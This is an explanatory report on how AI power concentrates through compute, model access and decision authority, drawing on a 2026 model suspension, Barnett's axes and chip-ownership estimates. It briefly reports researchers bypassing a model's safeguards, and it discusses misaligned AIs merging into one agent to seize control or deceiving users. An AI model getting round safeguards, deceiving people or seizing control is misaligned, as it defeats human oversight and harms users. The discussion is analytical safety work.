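# Three ways AI power can be concentrated: control of compute, access to models and authority over decisions

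## What can be concentrated in AI

Concentration of AI means that a few states, companies or people hold something that everyone else needs in order to build, use or direct AI systems. People use the phrase for different things. Some mean the specialised computer chips that AI runs on, which a handful of very large companies own in bulk. Others mean the most capable models, which most people cannot use. Still others mean the authority to decide what a company builds, who may have it, and when it must be switched off. In *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, the researcher Matthew Barnett called the word too ambiguous to use on its own and proposed his own axes for dividing it.

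Most arguments about the concentration of AI power concern control of compute, access to models or authority over decisions. The three are often concentrated together, but they don't have to be. This is easiest to see by following a single model through everyone who has some control over it.

### One model, from chips to users

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The US government forced it offline three days later, and it came back on 1 July.

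An AI model needs compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. The chips are housed in data centres, which are large collections of networked servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, also counts the supporting software and infrastructure as compute. Anthropic (2026) wrote in April that it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, with Amazon as its main cloud provider (the company that rents it computers over the network). The owners of the chips depend in turn on the firms that design and make them. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes how an older product, the ChatGPT application, relied on the model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made.

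Pre-training is the stage of training that uses the most compute. Engineers feed the model billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units connect. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Later rounds of training need less compute and more human labour, and they shape how the model behaves. Anthropic used those rounds to train Fable 5 towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. A cloud company does not get a say over that document just by owning the machines.

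Training produces an enormous file containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model and change it. Anthropic did not publish the weights of Fable 5. Anthropic's system card (2026), the technical account that accompanied the release, describes Fable 5 and a second product, Claude Mythos 5, as the same weights in two configurations. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it. A member of the public and a vetted partner could therefore be using the same model with very different access to it.

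Somebody then has to host the model, which means running it on servers and answering the requests that come in. Anthropic does this itself and also sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, Amazon copies the model maker's software into accounts that Amazon's own team owns and operates, according to *Data protection* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The model maker cannot enter those accounts or read what customers type there. But Amazon does not set all the rules for the models it hosts. When the successor model, Fable 5.1, arrived in September, AWS (2026) told customers that Anthropic had placed it in a category with additional policies on data retention, safety review and access, which apply wherever anyone offers the model. As a commenter under Barnett's post pointed out, hosting an AI need not bring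 practical control, because the host may owe its customers legal duties that it cannot breach without enormous cost.

Deployment means making an AI system available for use by the developer's own staff or by outsiders. Release means giving other people access to the model, either as downloadable weights or through an interface the developer runs. Before Fable 5 was released, Anthropic's specialists wrote up what the model could do, colleagues commented, and one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision on how its abilities affected the company's risk assessment. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 went to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers who already had its predecessor.

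The last thing that can be concentrated is the use of trained models. Running a model is called inference, and every request takes compute, so a shortage of compute can limit use even when the developer is willing to share the model. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for general public*, subscribers would have Fable 5 in their plans until 22 June and might then need paid credits "until capacity expands".

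Anthropic also limits what users may do. Its terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and automated filters on Fable 5 screen for distillation as well as work on frontier AI development, hacking, biology and chemistry. Distillation means training another model on Claude's outputs, which transfers some of Claude's ability without access to its weights. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!*, a commentary on the release from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected to the ban on developing competing models, arguing that people should be able to use a product for any legitimate purpose.

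On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company called the affair a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but complied. It shut off both models for everyone because, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

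Amazon's part in this is odd because it was a main supplier of Anthropic's computing and hosted the model, yet it affected the outcome through a research finding that reached the government, without interfering with the power supply.

### What each holder can do

By supplying or withholding capacity, the owner of compute can determine who can attempt a large training run and how many people a finished model can serve. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that developers cannot run some experiments without large amounts of compute. The owner has the most power over developers with neither their own chips nor a long contract, and almost none over someone who wants to run a small model on a laptop.

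What people can do with a model depends on the kind of access they have. The *International AI Safety Report* ranks the kinds of access from most closed to most open. At the most closed level, nobody outside the developer can use the model. At the next levels, people can use it inside one application, then through an interface for programmers, then with permission to fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes while the weights stay with the developer. Above these are open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and at the most open level developers also release the training data and code. Releasing the weights matters more than the other steps because anyone who has them can copy the model, strip out its safeguards and pass it on, while customers without them can use the model only as long as the developer and the host keep providing it.

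Whoever holds decision authority can start, permit, forbid or stop a project and decide how a model behaves, even without owning any chips or model weights. In June the US government held neither the weights of Fable 5 nor the chips that served it, but it still took away the model, which Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It could do so because Anthropic controlled the service and obeyed. Formal authority is effective only to the extent that someone can make sure the decision is carried out.

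One party can control compute, access to models and decisions at once. Google owns chips, trains models on them, sells access and decides what to release. These forms of control are still distinct, and other classifications also separate them. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, sorts collectively run AI projects first by the resource a community holds in common, such as data, compute or models, and then, on another axis, by how the community governs it.

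### Chips, copies and orders

Compute is physical, and a chip being used for one company's training run cannot be used for another's at the same time. Sastry and colleagues point out that governments can therefore find chips, count them and keep people from getting them, and that the supply chain has several bottlenecks. All of these properties are weaker in trained models. Chips are also slow to arrive, so leads and shortages in compute tend to last. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom, for example, covers several gigawatts of capacity (the industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw), and Anthropic expected the first of it in 2027.

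Model weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in about four and a half hours and a ten-gigabit line in under half an hour. Once weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. Download sites can remove a file, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who saved it can post it again. Unpublished weights can also be stolen. Anthropic's system card says that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered biological abilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the weights.

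A copy of a model is still useless without hardware that can run it, and the hardware needed depends heavily on the model's size. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models released in February 2026 with compressed versions for people's own machines, as a sign that open weights no longer serve only those with powerful computers. Access to chips still limits who can run the largest models.

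Decisions can change overnight and later be reversed. Anthropic turned Fable 5 off on 12 June and on again on 1 July, and neither step required anyone to build or move a chip. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, the same order could not have turned off the copies already in circulation. A survey on 11 June of who owned chips and who used which model would have given no sign of the next day's shutdown. Anticipating it would have required knowing who could issue such an order and who would carry it out.

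### States, companies and people inside them

Each of the three can be concentrated at several levels. The world's best models may be spread across ten rival companies that all answer to the same government. Or a country may have a single leading developer in which dozens of people must agree on any decision. The researcher Richard Ngo, whom Barnett quotes, describes a spectrum from one organisation in one country to many organisations and countries. This spectrum is useful, but it combines organisations and countries into one scale and leaves out how power is distributed within a company.

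The June order affected every level at once. The United States used its law to keep the citizens of every other state from a model, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called an escalation in the American use of export controls. The order also overrode a company's judgement about its own product and divided that company's employees by citizenship. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an example of concentration inside an organisation that doesn't involve the state, because many people gather the evidence but one of them makes the determination.

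It also matters whether the power is power to do something, such as find a flaw in a piece of software, or power over other people, which is the ability to make them do, or go without, something against their will. A hospital that uses Mythos 5 to secure its systems gains power to do something, while Anthropic exercises power over a customer when it refuses them. People who can do far more than everyone else may be able to use that ability to command others and, at the extreme, to seize power. But anyone who claims that the first kind of power will lead to the second needs to argue for it in each case.

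*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that concentrated power is at its worst when the people it affects cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain review. This is a fair test of whether power has become concentrated. A programmer who lost access to Fable 5 in June could switch to another company's model that evening, but an employee whose boss monitors the staff with AI usually cannot switch, however many firms compete to sell the software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentration at any level does not by itself establish catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Spreading powerful abilities widely is not automatically safe either, because somebody still has to monitor their use.

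### How two people can both be right

People can disagree about whether AI is concentrated because they are answering different questions. One person may say it is concentrated because a few companies own most of the chips, while another says it is spreading fast because anyone can download a good model. Neither is mistaken, since the first is describing control of compute and the second is describing access to models, and more facts about chips or downloads would not resolve their disagreement.

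The same data can suggest both that AI is becoming more concentrated and that it is becoming less so. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recorded business ties between AI companies and computed a standard index of concentration, which adds up the squares of the companies' shares of those ties and reaches one for a monopoly. The index does not measure who owns chips or makes sales. Chips and computing hardware scored 0.054 and models 0.036, about what one would get from 18 and 28 companies of equal size. From December 2022 to June 2026, after a dip in the first year, the share of ties belonging to the best-connected tenth of companies rose, which suggests growing concentration. But the number of equal-sized companies implied by the index also rose, which suggests falling concentration.

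Confusing control of compute, access to models and authority over decisions becomes harmful when governments base policy on it. A government can help university researchers by buying them credits with existing cloud companies. Sastry and colleagues grant that this is quick to administer, but it can strengthen the largest owners of compute. Restricting open-weight models may keep dangerous abilities from some people who would misuse them, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that it may also deepen dependence on foreign infrastructure and rules in countries with little computing of their own. Publishing a large model's weights does more for access than almost anything else a developer can do, but it doesn't change who owns the chips, and the developer permanently gives up the power to switch the model off.

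## Matthew Barnett's three axes and the objection that they depend on each other

Barnett published *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* on 21 October 2024 in response to a remark by Richard Ngo. People who worry about advanced AI often argue over whether takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, will be fast or slow. Ngo now preferred to ask how concentrated takeoff would be, on a range from a single organisation to many organisations and countries. Barnett agreed this mattered a great deal, but thought "concentrated" could mean at least three things.

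### Development, services and control

Barnett's first axis is AI development, or how few organisations make the leading models. He suggested measuring it by the top developers' share of the market or of technical contributions, counted in compute, revenue or research breakthroughs. The second is service provision, or how few companies run models on their servers and offer them to others. The third is control, or who directs the AIs and picks their tasks. Control is most concentrated when every major AI system takes orders from one person, such as the US president, and most diffuse when billions of people each direct AI for their own purposes. Barnett also counted control as diffuse if billions of separate AI agents pursue their own objectives, so it can be diffuse on his axis without any human having it.

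Barnett argued that each axis can vary independently of the others. For example, a few developers might make all the best models but license them to many companies that run them on their own servers, so development would be concentrated and services diffuse. Or a few providers might host nearly all the models while customers kept broad freedom in how they used and fine-tuned them, so services would be concentrated and control diffuse.

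In 2024 Barnett thought that development was clearly becoming concentrated. He saw moderately strong evidence that services were consolidating too, as larger companies built out their infrastructure. Control looked more diffuse to him, because large numbers of users shaped what AI was applied to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a later estimate that fits his views on development and services. Tully and colleagues (2025) estimated that the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Barnett's view on control is harder to check because it depends on what counts as control.

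### Where the axes fit compute, access and authority

Barnett has no separate axis for compute, although his first two axes both depend on it. Suppose five companies own all the chips and fifty others rent them to train models. Development would look diffuse, even though all fifty developers relied on the same five companies for chips. Barnett lists compute as one measure of a developer's share, but a developer can use a lot of compute without owning any.

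Barnett's closest axis to model access is service provision, but the number of providers doesn't measure how many people can use their models. One company can serve a billion people, and adding nine more doesn't help a customer whom all ten turn away. In June 2026, the public had access to Fable 5 and vetted partners had access to Mythos 5, a difference that counting providers would not have revealed.

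Of Barnett's three axes, control matches the categories in this report least closely, because it covers both a user who asks a model to draft a contract and a developer or state that overrules the user. Directing a model from day to day is part of model access, while overruling the user takes decision authority. On 12 June one government stopped all of the hundreds of millions of people who could direct Fable 5 the day before. Developers can overrule users more quietly. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recounts that Anthropic reversed course after researchers criticised it for altering model behaviour without telling users.

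*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper on computer systems in which AI makes some of the decisions, defines terms for this kind of dependence. It distinguishes who decides from who may change the decider. It describes every decision by the decider's options, the information available and the standard for judging the result. One decision dominates another if its outcome determines any of these three for the other. A user who picks a task for Claude makes a real decision, but Anthropic's choice of which requests to block dominates it by removing options. In June the government's order dominated Anthropic's decision about whether to offer the model.

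### Would diffuse control prevent a single misaligned AI?

Barnett applied his distinction to misalignment, in which an AI system has goals at odds with human values. A common fear is that all the powerful AIs in the world could in effect merge into one agent with one goal and seize control by force. Barnett argued that this fear assumes concentration on the third axis, with the AI itself as the controller. If many users keep giving the AIs different tasks and fine-tuning them differently, the AIs are less likely to pursue the same objective. A unified agent stronger than the rest of the world combined would then be less likely, even if a few companies built and hosted all the AIs.

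Users' instructions change a model's behaviour a lot. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from different developers, each with five prompts, one neutral and four that gave it a persona such as a utilitarian or a Taoist. The 25 combinations responded to scenarios and judged one another's responses against a written set of values. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model explained 21%. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million forced choices from five models and varied the task in which each choice came up, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Changing the task shifted the rate at which a model traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, by a median factor of 2.47.

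Neither result is enough to support Barnett's argument. The 21% share of variance measures only differences among the five models tested, so it would not reflect a disposition they all shared. Chang and colleagues measured average behaviour, which they contrast with the search for rare but catastrophic failures, and a hidden readiness to seize power would be one of those failures. Some of Trhlik and colleagues' findings even suggest that models can behave alike. All five models shifted their favouritism towards countries of the Global South when the task was a video-blog script, and the broad ordering of outcomes across categories stayed the same when the task changed.

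A user who directs a copy of a model sets its task, but not the dispositions that the developer trained into it. If a million accountants and a million novelists use the same model, and it tends to deceive people whenever it can get away with it, all two million have the same problem, even if the copies don't conspire. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* makes a related point about ordinary failures: several parties can lose control at the same moment, and when so many companies depend on three developers, their systems may fail together.

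Fine-tuning goes further than prompting, but customers of at least one leading developer are losing that option. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to newcomers on 7 May 2026, and in July to organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs, and their existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the base models. People can still fine-tune open-weight models.

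Barnett's argument also comes close to assuming its conclusion, because if users stay in control of the AIs, then the AIs have not taken over. The fact that millions of people give a model orders on a normal day is weak evidence that they would keep control of it if it tried to escape their control. Many independently trained models would probably be better protection than many users of one model. But that requires diffusion of development, which Barnett treats as unnecessary.

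### The dependency objection

A commenter under the post argued that the three dimensions form a dependency chain. If either development or services are concentrated, the commenter wrote, whoever holds them can easily cut off everyone else during takeoff, and probably will. If both are diffuse, control must be diffuse too, because the commenter saw nothing that would stop someone with the hardware and software from controlling the AI.

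Barnett replied that someone who rents a server from Amazon decides what runs on it, even though Amazon has the final say in a dispute. Amazon depends on its customers' money and could not use all those servers itself, so it leaves customers a lot of discretion. Contracts and law might protect the user further, as they protect a bank's account holders. Barnett added that the AIs might resist a host that broke its obligations.

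Barnett then conceded that people might think control over AI was spread out and later discover that it had been concentrated all along, because of who built or hosted the systems. The government might also have had real control all along, since it could pass a law to nationalise AI. He considered such cases mistakes about who was really in control rather than flaws in the framework. For example, if OpenAI could seize every AI it hosts without ruining its business, anyone who had thought it couldn't would have misjudged OpenAI's position on one axis.

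Barnett and the commenter were partly arguing about different kinds of independence. Two things are conceptually independent if we can coherently describe a world that has one without the other. They are causally independent if getting one does not make it easier to get the other. Barnett's examples show that the axes are conceptually independent, while the commenter was denying that they are causally independent.

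Forms of power are often distinct, but one can still be converted into another. *Extreme power concentration* uses Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political. A businessman can turn money into political influence by backing a politician, yet a powerful FBI official may struggle to become rich or famous. Control of compute can likewise lead to control of models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes a loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure.

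If Barnett defends his framework by treating every apparent counterexample as a mistake about who was in control, then no event could show that the axes depend on each other. That is fine for a set of definitions, and Barnett said he was mostly drawing distinctions, not predicting the future. But his argument about misalignment is a prediction, and it holds only if control stays diffuse while development and services become concentrated. This requires the axes to be at least partly causally independent, which the definitions can't establish.

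The commenter was wrong about the other half of the chain. Diffuse development and diffuse services do not guarantee diffuse control, because many developers and hosts can be subject to the same government. For example, the US government could have sent orders like the one in June to ten American developers.

### Everyday control and control in a conflict

Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* offers an economic theory of what the final say is worth. It divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover whatever the contract leaves out. It defines ownership of something as holding the residual rights over it.

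Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), illustrates this with a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two firms sign a long contract on the quantity, quality and price of the coal, but can't foresee every impurity that might matter. Ten years later the mine's owner supplies high-ash coal, which is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and demands a high price for switching to cleaner coal. The plant has no good alternative because it would have to haul coal from another mine. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A plant owner who expects it may build halfway between several mines, or buy the mine.

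A company that rents chips or a model controls how it uses them within the terms of its contract, but the owner decides any conflict the contract doesn't cover. This matters more when the tenant can't easily leave. A company that can move its work to another cloud in a week has little to fear, but one whose software runs on only one supplier's chips is in the same position as a company that has built next to the mine. Hart makes a further point that weakens the commenter's case: buying the mine isn't worth much if its manager is indispensable, because the manager can still demand a high price to cooperate. Similarly, someone who seized a rented cluster of chips would get the machines without the people who know how to train a model on them.

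Control can also change hands when circumstances change. Hart describes a model by Aghion and Bolton in which a manager runs the company in good times and the investor takes over in bad times. Kaplan and Strömberg found that real venture capital contracts often work like this, with investors gaining control of the board if earnings fall below a set level. Anyone who looked at such a company in a good year would conclude that the founder was in charge, and we could make the same mistake about the users of AI.

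Barnett's example of a rented server has a real counterpart in a dispute between Amazon and Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Parler rented its servers from Amazon, which took it offline after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 for failing to remove posts that called for violence. Parler sued, arguing that the contract required 30 days' notice. But *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that another clause let Amazon terminate the contract immediately if it had the right to suspend the service, and that a breach by Parler gave it that right. O'Brien (2021) reported in *Amazon doesn't have to restore Parler web service, judge says* that the judge declined to order Amazon to put Parler back online but did not dismiss Parler's underlying claims.

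Amazon's dependence on revenue did little to protect Parler. A host that dropped all its customers would wreck its business, as Barnett says, but it can usually afford to lose one. Parler found another host, and Eric Goldman's blog blames Parler for relying on a single supplier for something so important. Contracts for AI also let providers withdraw services. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster.

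The comparison with a rented server is weakest during takeoff, which is the period the commenter was specifically discussing. Barnett's host rents out its servers because it can't use them all profitably itself. If a company could earn more by running AI workers on its own chips than by renting them out, it would have a reason to stop renting. Chips would also be scarce in that situation, so its customers would have fewer other companies to rent from.

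### Worlds with only one kind of concentration

Each of the imaginary worlds below has exactly one kind of concentration.

| What is concentrated | The world | Is it stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Three companies own nearly all the chips, and the law makes them rent to anyone at a published price. Hundreds of groups train and share models. No single body can give them all orders. | Fairly stable in ordinary times. Fragile in a shortage or a conflict, when the owners gain most by keeping the chips. |
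| Model access | Thousands of organisations own chips. Citizens across many countries have voted to let only a few licensed laboratories use the most capable model. | Probably unstable. Others have the chips to build their own, and the weights may leak. |
| Decision authority | Thousands of organisations own chips and hold good models. One government office can order any of them to stop. | Stable only while the office can find and punish people who disobey. |

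The world with concentrated compute is the closest to what already exists. *Extreme power concentration* notes that people who run open-weight models at scale still depend on a few hardware suppliers. This world would last only if the law held in a crisis.

If access alone were concentrated, it would probably widen. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) give two small examples in *Democratising AI*. Google researchers withheld the code for a method of cloning a visual style, and one person reproduced the method in 11 days. Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them a week later. A leading model would take longer to reproduce, so a few laboratories could keep exclusive access for a while, and for longer if they also held most of the chips.

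If people ignore an office with concentrated authority over decisions, its authority is only nominal. If they obey it, the office may be able to order them to hand over their chips and models too, which would concentrate compute, model access and authority together. So the axes do depend on each other in some cases, but the dependence doesn't always run from hardware to control.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

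Seger and colleagues had made the same kind of complaint a year before Barnett, but about the opposite word, "democratise". Companies such as Stability AI, Meta and Microsoft were promising to democratise AI, and it wasn't clear what they meant. Their paper separates four meanings. Democratising use lets more people use AI, democratising development lets more people help build it, democratising profits spreads the money it makes, and democratising governance spreads influence over decisions about how people use, develop and share it.

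Use and development mostly concern model access, although development also needs compute, and the paper suggests widening access to it with grants and cloud services. Governance is close to decision authority. Profits have no counterpart among Barnett's axes, even though revenue pays for the next generation of chips. The paper discusses a proposal called the Windfall Clause, under which a company binds itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they ever exceed a large share of the world's economic output, such as 1%.

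These aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Relatively few people would benefit much from using it directly, and someone could repurpose it to find new toxins. The public might reasonably prefer that only designated users run it while everyone gets the medicines, in which case democratising governance would mean restricting use. They give governance precedence in such cases because they hold that wide access is desirable only if it fits the interests and values of the people it affects.

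Barnett's control axis concerns who actually directs the AIs, while Seger and colleagues care about whether people have a fair say in the rules. Barnett would count a billion users each directing their own copy of a model as diffuse control, but those users could have no influence over what the developer trains next or whom it refuses to serve.

The difference matters for open-weight models. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, defended the open release of the company's image generator by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". As Seger and colleagues point out, he was arguing for spreading control over AI and did not address who should decide whether to release a model. Stability AI alone decided to make its model available to everyone. A citizens' assembly chosen by lot, one of the methods the paper recommends, could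 just as legitimately vote to keep a model from almost everyone.

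## Who owns AI chips, who uses them, and Anthropic's lease from SpaceX

A few large companies own most of the world's AI chips, while some of the leading model developers rent nearly all of theirs. How concentrated compute looks therefore depends on whether one counts owners or users. The most detailed public estimates of ownership and use come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI.

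### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch converts other chips by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the speeds in manufacturers' specifications, but a chip's actual speed depends on the work it is doing.

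Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These American companies, known as hyperscalers, have the largest fleets of data centres. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the five.

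No public register of chip owners exists, so Epoch estimates ownership from sales. It first estimates how many chips each vendor sold, mainly from vendors' reported revenue. It then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centres. Because many inputs are uncertain, Epoch runs simulations across their plausible values and reports the median result.

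Epoch's method has some gaps. It leaves out chips smuggled into China and puts a significant minority of chips in a category called "Other". It also assigns ownership informally, so a data centre listed under one technology company may partly belong to outside investors. But none of these gaps is likely to change the main result, that five companies own well over half of the total.

### Who uses them

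OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google and Meta have enormous fleets of chips, but the divisions that build their frontier models, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, get only part of them. The rest of Google's chips, for instance, serve its cloud customers, search engine and advertising. SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, was a separate company called xAI until Elon Musk merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX.

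Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for all five developers. They cover research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
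| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first. OpenAI's estimate is among the best supported because the company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into chips using Nvidia's sales mix in each year and the power each type of server needs. A check against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave a similar figure of 1.64 million.

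The estimate for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a rival and not a neutral source, and Epoch allowed for a larger error. The estimates for Google and Meta are uncertain partly because the line between work on frontier models and work on advertising isn't always clear.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 add up to about 20 million H100-equivalents, but companies need time to install chips. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%. So the five probably used less than half of the world's compute, though they could have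 used slightly more than half. Smaller developers, people running open-weight models and the systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed probably used much of the rest.

The developers' share of the world's compute is probably growing. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and keep growing a third faster than the world total, which would give them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

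Newer figures for single companies suggest the table is already out of date. Two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans said it would have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, gives 5 gigawatts. Either figure would mean Anthropic's capacity had more than doubled in a year. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts running by the end of September, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租算力* (2026), but it rents much of that to others.

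### The same index gives three answers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, take each company's share of the market as a percentage, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* used this index with fractions in place of percentages, so its score of 0.054 for chips and hardware equals 540 on this scale. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

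For chip owners, Google's 25% share adds 625 to the index. The other four hyperscalers hold 46% between them, which adds at least 529, the amount if each held 11.5%. Together these come to about 1,150. The true figure must be higher, because the four shares are not exactly equal and the owners of the other 29% also add to the index.

Users' market shares depend on how the market is defined. Among the five developers alone, OpenAI has 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. Of all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, OpenAI uses 11% and SpaceXAI 4%.

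| What is counted | Index | Number of equal-sized companies with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI chips | at least 1,150 | at most 9 |
| Five frontier developers among themselves | 2,220 | 4.5 |
| The same five as shares of all compute in use | at least 325 | at most 31 |

Under the American guidelines, the same five developers are either highly concentrated or far below that level, depending on which score is used. The score of 2,220 is the easiest to misread. Any five companies score at least 2,000 when their shares are calculated from the group's own total, so most of the score comes from the decision to count five. It is informative only if no company outside the list could do what those five do.

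The right group to count depends on which power is in question. Someone worried that developers could lose their chips should count owners, while someone worried that few organisations can train a frontier model should count the developers with enough compute to do it. The low score for all users is most relevant to who gets AI to do work for them across the economy, although it doesn't measure how good their models are.

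The index also treats every company as an independent decision-maker. All five hyperscalers are American, and the US government can give them orders. If we group chips by the government that has authority over their owners, the US share is at least 71% and the index is at least 5,000.

### Why chips can be controlled at all

Chips are easier to control than other things AI needs because people can find, count and withhold them, and only a few companies make them, as Sastry and colleagues point out. A large data centre is also hard to hide, partly because it uses so much electricity. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.5 million American homes.

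Epoch's work is evidence that people can count chips. Epoch is an outside group with no legal authority, yet it used sales reports and figures on electrical power to estimate who holds most of the world's supply.

The supply chain is even more concentrated upstream. Epoch's ownership data covers chips from five companies: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. All but Huawei rely mostly on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture their most advanced chips. TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print extremely fine patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Only a few plants can package the memory and the processor together.

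A shortage at any of these steps limits everyone downstream, including the hyperscalers. A government with authority over one of the steps can try to keep chips from a whole country, as the United States does with China through export controls. But this power mostly affects future supply. ASML can refuse to sell a machine, and Nvidia can refuse to sell a chip, but neither can normally take back what it has sold.

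The other end of the chain has more ordinary bottlenecks. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that the industry had a huge shortage of power and labour. The Indian Express reports that TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York, had to compete for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium.

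Once chips are installed, the company that owns them has the most direct control. Anthropic's lease from SpaceX is a good case for studying how much that control matters, because SpaceX is also a competitor and both companies have had to disclose the terms.

### Anthropic rents Colossus

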